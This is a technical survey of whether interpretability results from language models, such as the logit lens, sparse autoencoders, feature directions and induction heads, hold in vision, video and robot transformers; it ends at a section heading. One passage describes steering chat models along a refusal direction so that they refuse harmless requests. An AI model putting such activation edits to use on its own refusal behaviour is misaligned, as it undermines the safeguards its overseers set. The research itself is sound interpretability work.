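# Which Interpretability Findings from Language Models Hold in Vision, Video and Robot Models

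## What was found in language models, and what would count as finding it again?

Mechanistic interpretability examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand. The field started with image models. Early work found units in image classifiers that respond to curves, and connections from those units to others that respond to more complex shapes. Many researchers turned to language after the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, became the dominant design. Most of the field's well-known results now come from language models.

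Transformers now also classify images, predict what happens next in a video, generate playable game scenes and drive robot arms. How many of the language results hold in these models matters partly for practical reasons, because tests of behavior only cover the situations that somebody thought to test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such tests alone cannot show that a model lacks a capability, since a test can only confirm that it has one. They also cannot give assurances about inputs outside the test set, which a robot in a warehouse meets every day.

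The universality hypothesis gives some reason to expect the language results to hold in vision, video and robot models. Under this hypothesis, networks trained separately on similar tasks develop similar internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which the same computational patterns recur, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves converge. Evidence from many models supports the weak version, but the strong version rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies found fragile. If only the weak version holds, a finding may depend on the type of model and the task, so researchers have to check it again whenever either changes.

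### Tokens, attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer works on a list of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In other models, it may be an image patch, a space-time block of video or a slot for a robot action. The network assigns each token a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which each layer then updates in turn.

Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens: for every token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens it has access to, and fetches a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the earlier contents in place. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, its value after layer ℓ is

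$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h'_k$ is the stream between the attention and the MLP of layer k. After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix $W_U$ that converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

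Much of the field depends on that sum. Because each component contributes a separate term, a researcher can examine what one head or layer added, remove it, or replace it.

### Four results from language models

The logit lens is a way of reading a model's middle layers. Normally the output head, a matrix $W_U$, acts only on the last layer's vector. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist also applied it to the vectors $h_\ell$ from earlier layers, computing $W_U h_\ell$ to get the words the model would predict if its computation stopped at layer $\ell$. Early layers tend to give scattered guesses, which later layers narrow toward the final answer. For example, if a twelve-layer model is given the input A B C A B, where C should come next, C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reach first place by the last layer.

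The lens is still widely used but has well-known faults. It relies on middle layers holding information in the format the output head uses. It also shows only what an observer can recover from a vector, which may not be what the model later uses. A variant called the tuned lens learns a small translation for each layer to correct the format, but its readings tend to skip the intermediate steps and resemble the final answer. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which decodes a middle-layer vector by its average effect on later outputs. Barez and colleagues report that it works best in a middle band of layers, roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

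Many neurons in language models respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, not to just one as researchers had once hoped. The superposition hypothesis explains these "polysemantic" neurons by proposing that a model stores more features (roughly, concepts) than it has neurons. The model does this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

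The usual tool for undoing this crowding is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and z gives the strength of each entry, with nearly all strengths at zero. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the copy $\hat{h}$, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many entries at once. Researchers have recovered millions of features from language models this way, and many are easier to describe than single neurons.

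Confidence in these dictionaries has since fallen. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there is room for every feature, and that SAEs can return interpretable features where there is no superposition. Two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Some features also miss obvious cases. A feature that seems to represent "starts with S" may stay at zero on the word "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction.

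The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If this is true, projecting the residual stream onto that direction should measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction should strengthen it. The best-known demonstration concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. When they added the resulting vector to the residual stream at one layer, for every token, the models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B normally gives a list when asked for three physical benefits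 of yoga, but with the vector added it declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Changing activations along a chosen direction to change a model's behavior is called steering.

The description of refusal as "a single direction" has proved less accurate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts that call for refusal or non-compliance, including unsafe requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, and several pairs came close to 0. Yet adding any one of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way. The choice of direction changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy, asking for the missing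 details or deflecting more softly. A direction can therefore control a behavior reliably without fully describing how the model represents it.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Given A B ... A, it raises the score of B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies some information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so B's vector contains information about A. When A appears again, the induction head uses that information to attend to B and copies B toward the output. Because this works for any A and B, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens.

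Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, each switching off an attention head. Induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as the models became much better at using their context. The researchers consider their evidence that these heads produce most of that improvement strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models. The basic mechanism is still accepted in 2026, but researchers now tend to treat induction heads as parts of wider circuits in which many features interact across layers.

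### Reading a model and intervening in it

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. The logit lens belongs to the first group, as does an SAE when a researcher only inspects which entries are active. Steering belongs to the second. Researchers working on images and robots also frequently use two other tools, one from each group.

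A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a model's activations, without changing the model. The variable might be the number of objects in a picture or the position of a robot's gripper. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information, but some of that accuracy may come from accidental regularities the probe learned from its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. Even if a probe passes this check, it does not show that later layers use the information.

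Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations. It replaces activations in one run with those from another and measures the change in output. Suppose a model counts two objects in one picture and one in another. An experimenter copies a single vector from the two-object run into the one-object run. If the answer changes from one to two, that vector affects the count. A robot's run extends over many time steps, and patching throughout the episode is called activation injection.

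### What changes outside language

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. A ViT classifier adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. The classifier's output head converts that token's final vector into scores for a fixed list of classes.

Contrastive image-text models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known and Google's SigLIP a close relative, have no such list. An image encoder and a text encoder are trained together on captioned pictures until each picture and its caption are close together in a shared space. Self-supervised encoders such as Meta's DINOv2 train on images alone, so getting class names from them requires adding a head afterward.

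Video encoders such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 take in blocks that span a small area of the picture over a few frames. During training the model has to predict hidden parts of a clip, in the form of the vectors that an encoder would assign to them. Generative world models produce the pictures themselves. They continue a video or a game scene, often in response to a player's actions. (A world model in general is any model whose internal states support prediction of how an environment changes, so a video encoder may qualify too.)

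Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that map camera images and an instruction to movements. Developers usually build them on a vision-language model, so a large part of a VLA is often a language model retrained to control a robot. Some VLAs output movements as tokens, while others use a separate part, called the action expert, to generate them as continuous values. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on a real robot.

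The residual sum also holds in vision, video and robot models that are transformers, and probes, SAEs, steering and patching need only modest adaptation to work on them. However, the setting differs from the one in which the language results made sense.

The output head is the clearest case. A language model trains on predicting the next token at every position, which fits $W_U$ to the vectors of all tokens. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out in *The Explainability Illusion* that in most ViT classifiers the head receives only the class token. The last layer's patch tokens therefore don't affect the training loss. Patch tokens in earlier layers do, because attention carries their contents to the class token, but nothing in training requires them to take a form the head can decode. Researchers apply the head to patch tokens anyway, a practice known as patch decoding, and whether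 the result means anything has to be tested. The classification head available for DINOv2 is one exception, because it takes in the average of the patch tokens along with the class token.

Vision, video and robot models also lack a language model's vocabulary to decode internal states into. A ViT classifier has only its list of classes. With CLIP, the researcher has to choose the words, then compare each patch with the text encoder's vector for a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". V-JEPA 2 is trained without a head that outputs labels, and an action expert outputs motion. The lack of names also makes SAE features harder to label. Text is already divided into concepts that people have words for, but many regularities of texture, lighting or movement have no name, so a feature in a video model may be real even if no one can label it.

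Induction heads depend on two further properties of text, which are that tokens can repeat exactly and that they come in order. Word pieces come from a fixed list, so the same one can appear again. Image inputs are continuous, and two patches of a photograph almost never have identical values. Attention in a language model runs only backward, from each token to earlier ones. In most image encoders, every patch can attend to every other patch, and the patches form a grid in which no single patch comes next.

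In robot models, the difficulty is measuring the effect of an intervention. A reader can recognize a language model's refusal from one sentence, but a robot arm makes many small movements, each of which changes the next camera image. An intervention may have to last for the whole rollout, with its effect measured in distances, speeds or success rates. A policy that the intervention has broken can also look much like one that it has steered.

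### Three levels of replication

Interpretability tools can be used on almost any kind of model, so saying that a language-model finding "also holds" in another kind can mean very little or a great deal. It helps to grade such results on three levels.

At level one, the method runs and gives plausible output. A researcher decodes the patches of an image and gets a map in the shape of the object, or trains an SAE and can name many of its entries. This is worth knowing, but people easily see meaning in pictures, and published examples tend to be the attractive ones.

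A finding reaches level two when the same pattern appears when measured against a baseline, such as random directions, shuffled labels, single neurons or an untrained network. Barez and colleagues count missing baselines among the persistent weaknesses of the whole field, including work on language models. A measurement at this level can overturn an impression formed at level one. For example, patch decoding produces orderly maps for CLIP, but Schaffer and colleagues found that the background patches scored higher on average than the object's patches in more than 95 percent of images for each of the three original CLIP models they tested.

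A finding reaches level three if intervening on the model has the same kind of effect on behavior as it does in a language model. For example, adding a refusal direction to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse. Adding a direction for "slow" to a robot policy's activations should likewise make the arm move slowly, and adding a random vector of the same length should not.

| Finding | Level one: plausible output | Level two: pattern against a baseline | Level three: effect on behavior |
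|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The output head gives sensible readings in middle layers | Readings pick out the right answer or place more often than a control does | Changing the decoded content changes the output to match |
| Superposition | An SAE yields entries that people can name | Entries explain activations better than neurons or random directions, and recur across seeds | Raising or removing an entry changes the matching behavior |
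| Feature directions | A direction separates examples of a concept | It does so better than random directions | Adding it shifts behavior as expected, and a random vector does not |
| Induction heads | A head's attention seems to link repeated content | The link is stronger than chance on controlled inputs | Switching the head off damages the completion of patterns |

Not all of the original language-model results reach level three, so it would be unfair to require more of image models. Refusal steering reaches it. Induction heads reach it in small models, but in large ones the evidence that they account for most learning from context is mainly correlational. The plain logit lens is only a way to observe a model, although researchers can also use the word directions from the Jacobian lens for steering. Superposition fits the scheme least well, because intervening on an SAE entry can show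 that the entry matters to the model's behavior, but not that the model has more features than neurons.

A result from a model that counts shapes passes level one but fails level three. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a twelve-layer ViT on 1,000 synthetic images, each with one to ten black squares and bars aligned to the patch grid. The model learned to count them with 100 percent accuracy. They then trained linear probes to read the total from single patches. In the final layers, a probe on one object's patch gave the correct total more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The probe results alone would suggest that the model stores the count in its object patches and uses it there to answer.

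Activation patching ruled this out. Huang and Chang took pairs of images with different numbers of objects and copied the vector of an object's patch from one run into the other. In the final layers, the swap left the prediction unchanged. If the head receives only the class token, a swap at the very end of the network cannot change the prediction, because no later step uses the patches. How well the probe result does at level two depends on the baseline. The probe easily beats guessing, but by the final layers the count can also be decoded from empty background patches, so it is not specific to the objects' patches.

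In the middle layers, the mismatch was reversed. Probes recovered the total poorly from an object's patch, but copying that patch from a two-object image to the same object's place in a one-object image changed the model's answer from one to two. With three or four objects, such swaps moved the answer toward the source image's count but did not reliably produce it. These results come from one model, toy pictures and 20 image pairs. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention uses the object patches in the middle layers and no longer needs them by the final layers.

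Similar gaps appear in much larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares probes with interventions in three models that handle both images and text. In one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes were tested on telling navigation problems from Boolean logic problems, with 250 examples of each. At layer 8, a probe using the whole activation vector was always right, but even single random directions were right 82.5 percent of the time on average, because the two kinds of problem are worded so differently. One direction had a far stronger effect under intervention than 100 random directions of equal length. It was right only 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so ranking directions by how well they identify the task would have ruled it out.

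## Can an image model's middle layers be read with its own output head?

The logit lens needs nothing beyond the model itself, so it was an obvious method to try on images. To decode the patches of a ViT classifier, a researcher runs an image through the network and saves the residual stream of every patch token at some layer. If the model normalizes the class token before the output head, the researcher normalizes the patch vectors the same way. The researcher then applies the head to each vector, as though it were the class token of the last layer, and keeps the logit for one class, say "elephant". These logits form a map when laid out on the patch grid, and people usually interpret its bright areas as places where the network detected an elephant. For CLIP, the score is the patch's cosine similarity to the text encoder's vector for "a photo of an elephant".

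Unlike a language model's head, the heads of most ViT classifiers are trained only on the class token. Patch tokens affect the prediction only through the class token's attention, which multiplies them by further learned matrices. A patch vector can therefore be useful to the classifier without resembling a class token. For example, it might encode evidence for "elephant" with the sign reversed, as long as the last layer reverses it again.

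### The early positive result

The first systematic test came in 2023 from Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They decoded seven ViT variants on photographs from ImageNet-S, ranking the classes by logit for each patch token. In the last layer, the correct class came first for 60.73 percent of patches in ViT-B/32, 67.04 percent in ViT-B/16 and 72.58 percent in the deeper ViT-L/16, all significantly above chance. (The letter gives the model's size and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels.) The correct class also ranked higher in later layers than in early ones. The variant whose head averages the patch tokens instead of using the class token had the lowest rate of the seven, 52.09 percent. Training the head on patches therefore did not by itself make single patches easier to decode.

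To find out how the patches acquire this content, Vilas and colleagues set the attention weights between different patch tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of patches whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.73 to 0.12 percent. Cutting the patches off from the class token instead had no effect. Patches apparently build up their class content by exchanging information with one another, although such a drastic intervention may well damage the vectors in other ways too.

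The head ranked the object's class first for 71.91 percent of object patches and 56.24 percent of background patches. When the researchers deleted the object's patches from the input, the head still ranked its class first for 38.68 percent of the remaining background patches. They explain that the head's vector for a class includes the surroundings in which the class usually appears. A high rate of correct patches is therefore poor evidence that a map marks the object.

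### Aligned, inverted and uninformative maps

Schaffer and colleagues compared the object with its background directly. For each image they averaged the scores of the object's patches, $S_{\mathrm{obj}}$, and those of the background patches, $S_{\mathrm{bg}}$. Their measure A is the share of images in which the object scores higher:

$$A = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\mathrm{obj}} > S_{\mathrm{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

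A model counts as aligned if A is at least 66.7 percent, inverted if A is below 33.3 percent, and unexplainable in between. The images come from PartImageNet++, a large collection of photographs with annotated objects. For most models, the study decoded the second-to-last layer, which is the last one whose patches affect the loss. For DINOv2, whose head also takes in patch tokens, it decoded the last layer.

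| Model | Training | Accuracy on these photographs | A | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Classification | 91.2% | 98.4% | Aligned |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | Classification with sharpness-aware minimization | 92.4% | 6.4% | Inverted |
| DeiT-B/16 | Classification | 95.6% | 92.2% | Aligned |
| DeiT-S/16 | Classification | 90.6% | 1.4% | Inverted |
| DINOv2-L/14 | Images alone, head added afterward | 92.6% | 63.5% | Unexplainable |
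| SigLIP-B/32 | Images with captions | – | 22.5% | Inverted |
| CLIP-B/16 | Images with captions | – | 2.0% | Inverted |

Of the 25 classifiers tested, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. All 41 contrastive image-text models were inverted. Accuracy does not explain the difference, since DeiT-S/16 classifies these photographs slightly better than the aligned ViT-S/16 does. Architecture does not explain it either, since the two ViT-B/16 models in the table have the same design. The developers trained one of them with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimization method that favors flat regions of the loss.

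The earlier result from Vilas and colleagues is consistent with these findings. Four of the seven variants they decoded have close counterparts here, and those counterparts all score above 97 percent. Their finding was sound for the kind of model they picked, but they could have reached the opposite conclusion with different classifiers.

Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The inverted classifiers stayed inverted when the researchers scored direction alone, so the cause isn't longer vectors on the object's patches pushing negative logits further down. DINOv2's official head takes an unusual input, so they trained new heads on the class token only. This changed A by at most 5.1 points and moved no model to a different category. They also trained a SigLIP model with a class token from scratch, because SigLIP's loss treats each image-caption pair separately, while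 CLIP's compares every pair in a batch. This model was also inverted. Larger training sets and longer training generally made contrastive models more inverted, so scale is unlikely to fix the problem. Using earlier layers does not help either, because they give uninformative maps in both kinds of model. Later layers become more aligned in ViT-B/16 and more inverted in CLIP.

An inverted map still contains information about location. A researcher who knew that CLIP-B/16's maps are inverted could flip them and find objects about as reliably as with ViT-B/16. But researchers need labeled objects to determine whether each model's maps are inverted, and one answer per model may not be enough. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, maps were aligned for non-animal classes and uninformative for animals. One layer earlier, maps were uninformative for non-animals and inverted for animals.

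Earlier researchers noticed inverted maps in CLIP and tried to correct them by altering the last attention layer or pruning features. Schaffer and colleagues question the assumption behind these corrections, that a properly working model should have aligned maps.

### How identical outputs can come with opposite maps

To see what determines the sign, Schaffer and colleagues trained several hundred small ViTs on artificial images. Each image was 20 pixels wide and consisted of random noise, with an 8-pixel square, the "object", at a random position. Some models learned to classify the object into 10 or 20 classes. Others learned to match it to a paired vector, as CLIP matches pictures to captions. The researchers changed how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's.

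This ratio had the largest effect of all the settings. Classifiers tended toward aligned maps when the background varied much more than the object, inverted maps when the object varied much more, and uninformative maps when the two varied by similar amounts. Contrastive models instead tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when the two varied by similar amounts. These were only tendencies, and in one contrastive setup, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced an aligned, an inverted and an uninformative model. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so the final loss and accuracy would not have shown which kind of map a model had.

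A theorem in the same paper explains how this is possible, using a toy transformer with one attention layer that classifies a single object among background patches. Let $e_n$ be the evidence for a given class in patch n, and let v be the sum of $e_n$ over all patches. The attention layer adds αv to every token, where α is a number set by the layer's weights. The class token starts with no evidence, so it ends up with αv. The head divides by α and takes the logarithm, which gives the class token a score of log v whatever α is. (This omits a constant for each class, which affects all tokens equally.) With suitable weights, this is the best possible classifier for the task.

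A patch token goes through the same attention layer, but the residual connection also preserves its own evidence. It ends up with $e_n + \alpha v$, and the head turns this into

$$s_n = \log\!\left(\frac{e_n + \alpha v}{\alpha}\right) = \log\!\left(v + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose an image has four patches. The object's patch has evidence 6 for the correct class and each of the three background patches has evidence 1, so v = 9.

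| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 15 ≈ 2.71 | log 10 ≈ 2.30 | Aligned |
| −1 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | log 8 ≈ 2.08 | Inverted |
| 1,000 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 9.006 ≈ 2.198 | log 9.001 ≈ 2.197 | Uninformative |

With α = −1, attention reverses the sign of the evidence it passes to the class token, and the head reverses it back. A patch's own evidence never went through attention, so the head's reversal gives it the wrong sign, and the patch with the most evidence gets the lowest score. With α = 1,000, the shared sum is so large that a patch's own contribution is negligible. The prediction is the same in all three cases.

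The theorem extends this to every positive α and every α of −1 or below. For all these values, the toy model computes the optimal classifier with identical outputs. If the object's class differs statistically from the background, the object scores higher than the background on average over images when α is positive, and lower when α is −1 or below. As α moves further from zero in either direction, the difference shrinks to zero in every image. Values between −1 and 0 are excluded because the logarithm may not exist there. With α = −0.5, for instance, the object's patch in the example would need the logarithm of 9 − 12, which is negative. Real classification heads have no logarithm, but Schaffer and colleagues show that removing it leaves the predicted class and the three kinds of map unchanged, and only the predicted probabilities are no longer exact.

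The proof shows that a low loss does not guarantee an aligned map. It covers only one attention layer and patches that the loss does not apply to, and it cannot predict which kind of map a real model will have. For an untested model, patch decoding stays at level one, plausible output, until someone measures it against labeled objects. In such tests, most of the classifiers reach level two, but CLIP does not. Neither Schaffer and colleagues nor Vilas and colleagues tested for level three by editing what the patches decode to.

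### Decoding into pictures

Even an aligned map can only decode a vector into classes on the model's list. In *Prisma*, a paper presenting a software toolkit for vision interpretability, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue that visual representations are too rich for logits and typically call for other kinds of decoding, such as generating an image. The Diffusion Lens, first developed for the text encoders of image generators, produces an image by passing a middle-layer vector through the encoder's final normalization and then into the generator.

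Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, tried the Diffusion Lens on the CLIP image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, a generator that can already turn CLIP vectors into pictures. The pictures decoded from the residual stream began to resemble the input around layer 30 of 48. Most of those decoded from the output of single attention heads looked like one another and unlike the input.

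Their own method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, isolates what one head contributes directly to the final output. The researchers run the encoder once on the real image and once on random noise. In the noise run they replace the head's output $x^*$ with

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$$

where x is the same head's output on the real image. They hold every later attention head and MLP at its output from the noise run, so that no later component can respond to the change, and let the generator draw the result. With this method, pictures from earlier heads also began to resemble the input.

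Takatsuki and colleagues ran two causal tests of the Diffusion Steering Lens, both on a handful of ImageNet photographs. In the first, they switched off heads one at a time. The more a head's picture resembled the input, the more switching it off tended to change the encoder's output. Pictures from the plain Diffusion Lens predicted this change less well. Some heads whose pictures closely resembled the input made little difference when switched off, perhaps because other components compensated. In the second test, they pasted an object such as a flower over each photograph and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures clearly showed the object. Switching off those heads moved the encoder's output back toward its output for the original photograph. The effect was larger than for the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and almost as large as for heads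 chosen by directly measuring the effect of removing them.

This is level-three evidence, but for a different claim from the one behind patch decoding. The tests concern which heads add an object to the output, and the researchers leave visualizing image tokens to future work. The method also requires a generator trained to produce images from the encoder's output. Most vision models lack one, and the generator can add details that were not in the encoder's output. Multiplying a difference by 100 may also change what it represents.

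### Reading image tokens with a language model's head

A vision-language model contains an image encoder, a small connector and a language model. The connector converts the encoder's patch vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the prompt. Researchers can therefore apply the language model's output head to an image token and get words from a vocabulary of many thousands. *CircuitProbe* (2025) describes the same procedure for video. At each layer, it adds up the probabilities of the word pieces in the name of the relevant object or action, such as "microwave", at the tokens that cover the object.

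*Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the image usually comes before the question and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the readings depend on the image alone. In one of its examples, tokens from a picture of a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers, but to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

However, vision-language models have a mismatch similar to the one in ViT classifiers. Training usually scores the language model's predictions only at text positions, so nothing requires the head to work on image tokens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that image tokens in layers 26 to 28 of a model decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component shared with ordinary text, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The result also depends on which words the head can choose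 from. In an example from *Revisit What You See* (2025), the head gave "sky" a probability of 0.02 percent over the full vocabulary and 93.44 percent over a restricted word list, for the same token near the top of a picture. The second number shows that "sky" was more likely than the few other words on the list, but it doesn't establish that the token represents sky.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how many image tokens are interpretable across 15 vision-language models. They built nine of the models by training a connector between one of three frozen image encoders and one of three frozen language models. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of its top five words matched the image. This rule is generous because the word could match something elsewhere in the picture, but GPT-5 agreed substantially with human raters on 1,020 cases.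 Averaged over all models and layers, 24 percent of image tokens were interpretable with the logit lens. The share was higher in late layers, reaching 60 to 80 percent in some models.

The average is low partly because a language model's head is built to predict the next word. When an image contained the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", as in "couch potato". LatentLens instead compares an image token with stored vectors of words in context, made by running nearly three million captions through the same language model. With this method, 68 percent of image tokens were interpretable. Even image tokens at the input most resembled word vectors from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, which helps explain why both the input vocabulary and the output head work poorly for reading image tokens.

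CLIP's patches evidently do contain information about what they depict, despite its inverted maps. CLIP was one of the three encoders, and after passing through a connector, its patches were about as readable as those of the other two. A purely linear connector worked nearly as well. A simple map can therefore extract the information if it is trained on patches, which CLIP's own projection never was.

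The tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer, is a less successful fix. Krojer and colleagues found that it did not make image tokens more interpretable. It imitates the model's final prediction, which is of little use at an image position. LatentLens also has a problem in that a few stored words can become the nearest match for most image tokens, regardless of the picture. In a November 2026 update, the researchers traced sharp drops in three models to this effect and largely removed them by rescaling the vectors. They have not tested whether the words they recover affect a model's later output.

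Two other methods include such tests. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) translates an image token at a given layer into words by running it through the model's remaining layers. It blocks the token's attention to every other token, so the result depends only on information the token already held at that layer. On Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five tasks, the correct word was among the top ten in 54.66 percent of cases, compared with 25.12 percent for Patchscopes, an older method that moves the vector into a different prompt.

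To change a concept, Banayeeanzade and colleagues compute the gradient g of a word's log-odds S with respect to the token's vector h, and take one step toward a target value S*:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{S^* - S}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}\, g$$

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the step stable. They then return the edited vector to the ordinary model with all attention restored. On a visual task with rendered scenes of simple shapes, these edits moved the answers toward the inserted concept more than edits based on other lenses did. The result is causal, but it is limited evidence about the readings, because the gradient is computed to raise the odds of a particular output word. An edit along it could succeed even if the model normally represents the concept some other way.

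Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend this reading to the image encoder. They adapt the Jacobian lens by measuring how small changes to an encoder patch affect the language model's last layer, and average these effects over many images and questions. This gives one matrix per encoder layer, which converts patch vectors into a form that the language head can decode. They first subtract the average vector of a set of reference photographs, because without this step words such as "photo" and "image" ranked highest for almost every picture.

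In Qwen3-VL-8B, object names became easier to read toward the end of the encoder and harder again in the first layers of the language model. Maps of a kitchen scene, which are level-one evidence, placed "banana", "apple" and "cup" in roughly the right spots. Huang and Wang chose the candidate words for each scene in advance. They colored a patch for a word if that word ranked anywhere in the top 10,000 of the vocabulary.

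They report interventions in the language model's layers. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag, asked for the country's capital, and replaced the part of the internal state associated with the country. When the flag was Canadian, replacing Canada with Australia changed the answer from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". Across many pairs of countries, replacing the directions for different forms of the country's name changed the answer to the new country's capital in fewer than half of cases. Replacing five directions chosen to reconstruct the internal state, excluding the directions for the capitals' names, did so in nearly all cases.

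Huang and Wang also ran the test both ways against a blank gray image. With 35 directions, inserting the country's components into the gray-image run restored the correct capital in about 85 percent of cases. Replacing those components in the original run with the gray image's usually left the answer intact, and only 15 percent of cases passed both tests. The model evidently had other routes from the flag to the capital that the decoded directions did not capture.

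## Do image models store more features than they have neurons?

A lens turns a patch's vector into a few words, but the vector may contain much more. Many studies assume that image models use superposition, which means storing more features than they have neurons. If the models do, examining neurons one at a time will mislead researchers, who first need a tool such as the SAE to separate the features.

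### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network needs three features: "wheel", "fur" and "window". It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

With feature strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the layer's activation vector is $h = z_1d_1+z_2d_2+z_3d_3$. A later layer can read a feature by projecting h onto its direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½, so the reading for feature i is

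$$d_i\cdot h = z_i-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}z_j$$

The last term is interference from the other features. When only one feature is active, the interference makes the other two readings negative, and the network can correct them with an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | h | Readings (wheel, fur, window) | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
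| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel and fur | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the readings still identify the right ones, but at half their strength. When three are active, their directions cancel and the information is lost. The overall error therefore depends on how often features appear together. If each feature independently appears in 5 percent of images, only about 5 percent of the images with any feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all images, that share rises to 57 percent.

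Features interfere with each other less in larger layers. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.036 (1/√768), so one other active feature barely changes a feature's reading. But the interference grows with the number of active features. If k others are active at the same strength, the interference is typically about √(k/768) of that strength, or 0.16 for 20 features and 0.81 for 500.

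Both neurons in the example respond to more than one feature, but neurons can do this even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so two neurons can represent them without interference, yet each neuron responds to both. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also distinguishes this from storing more features than neurons.

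Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that neurons respond to unrelated things, that features outnumber neurons, and that an SAE's entries are the features the network uses. Papers on image models often don't distinguish between these claims.

### Polysemantic neurons in image models

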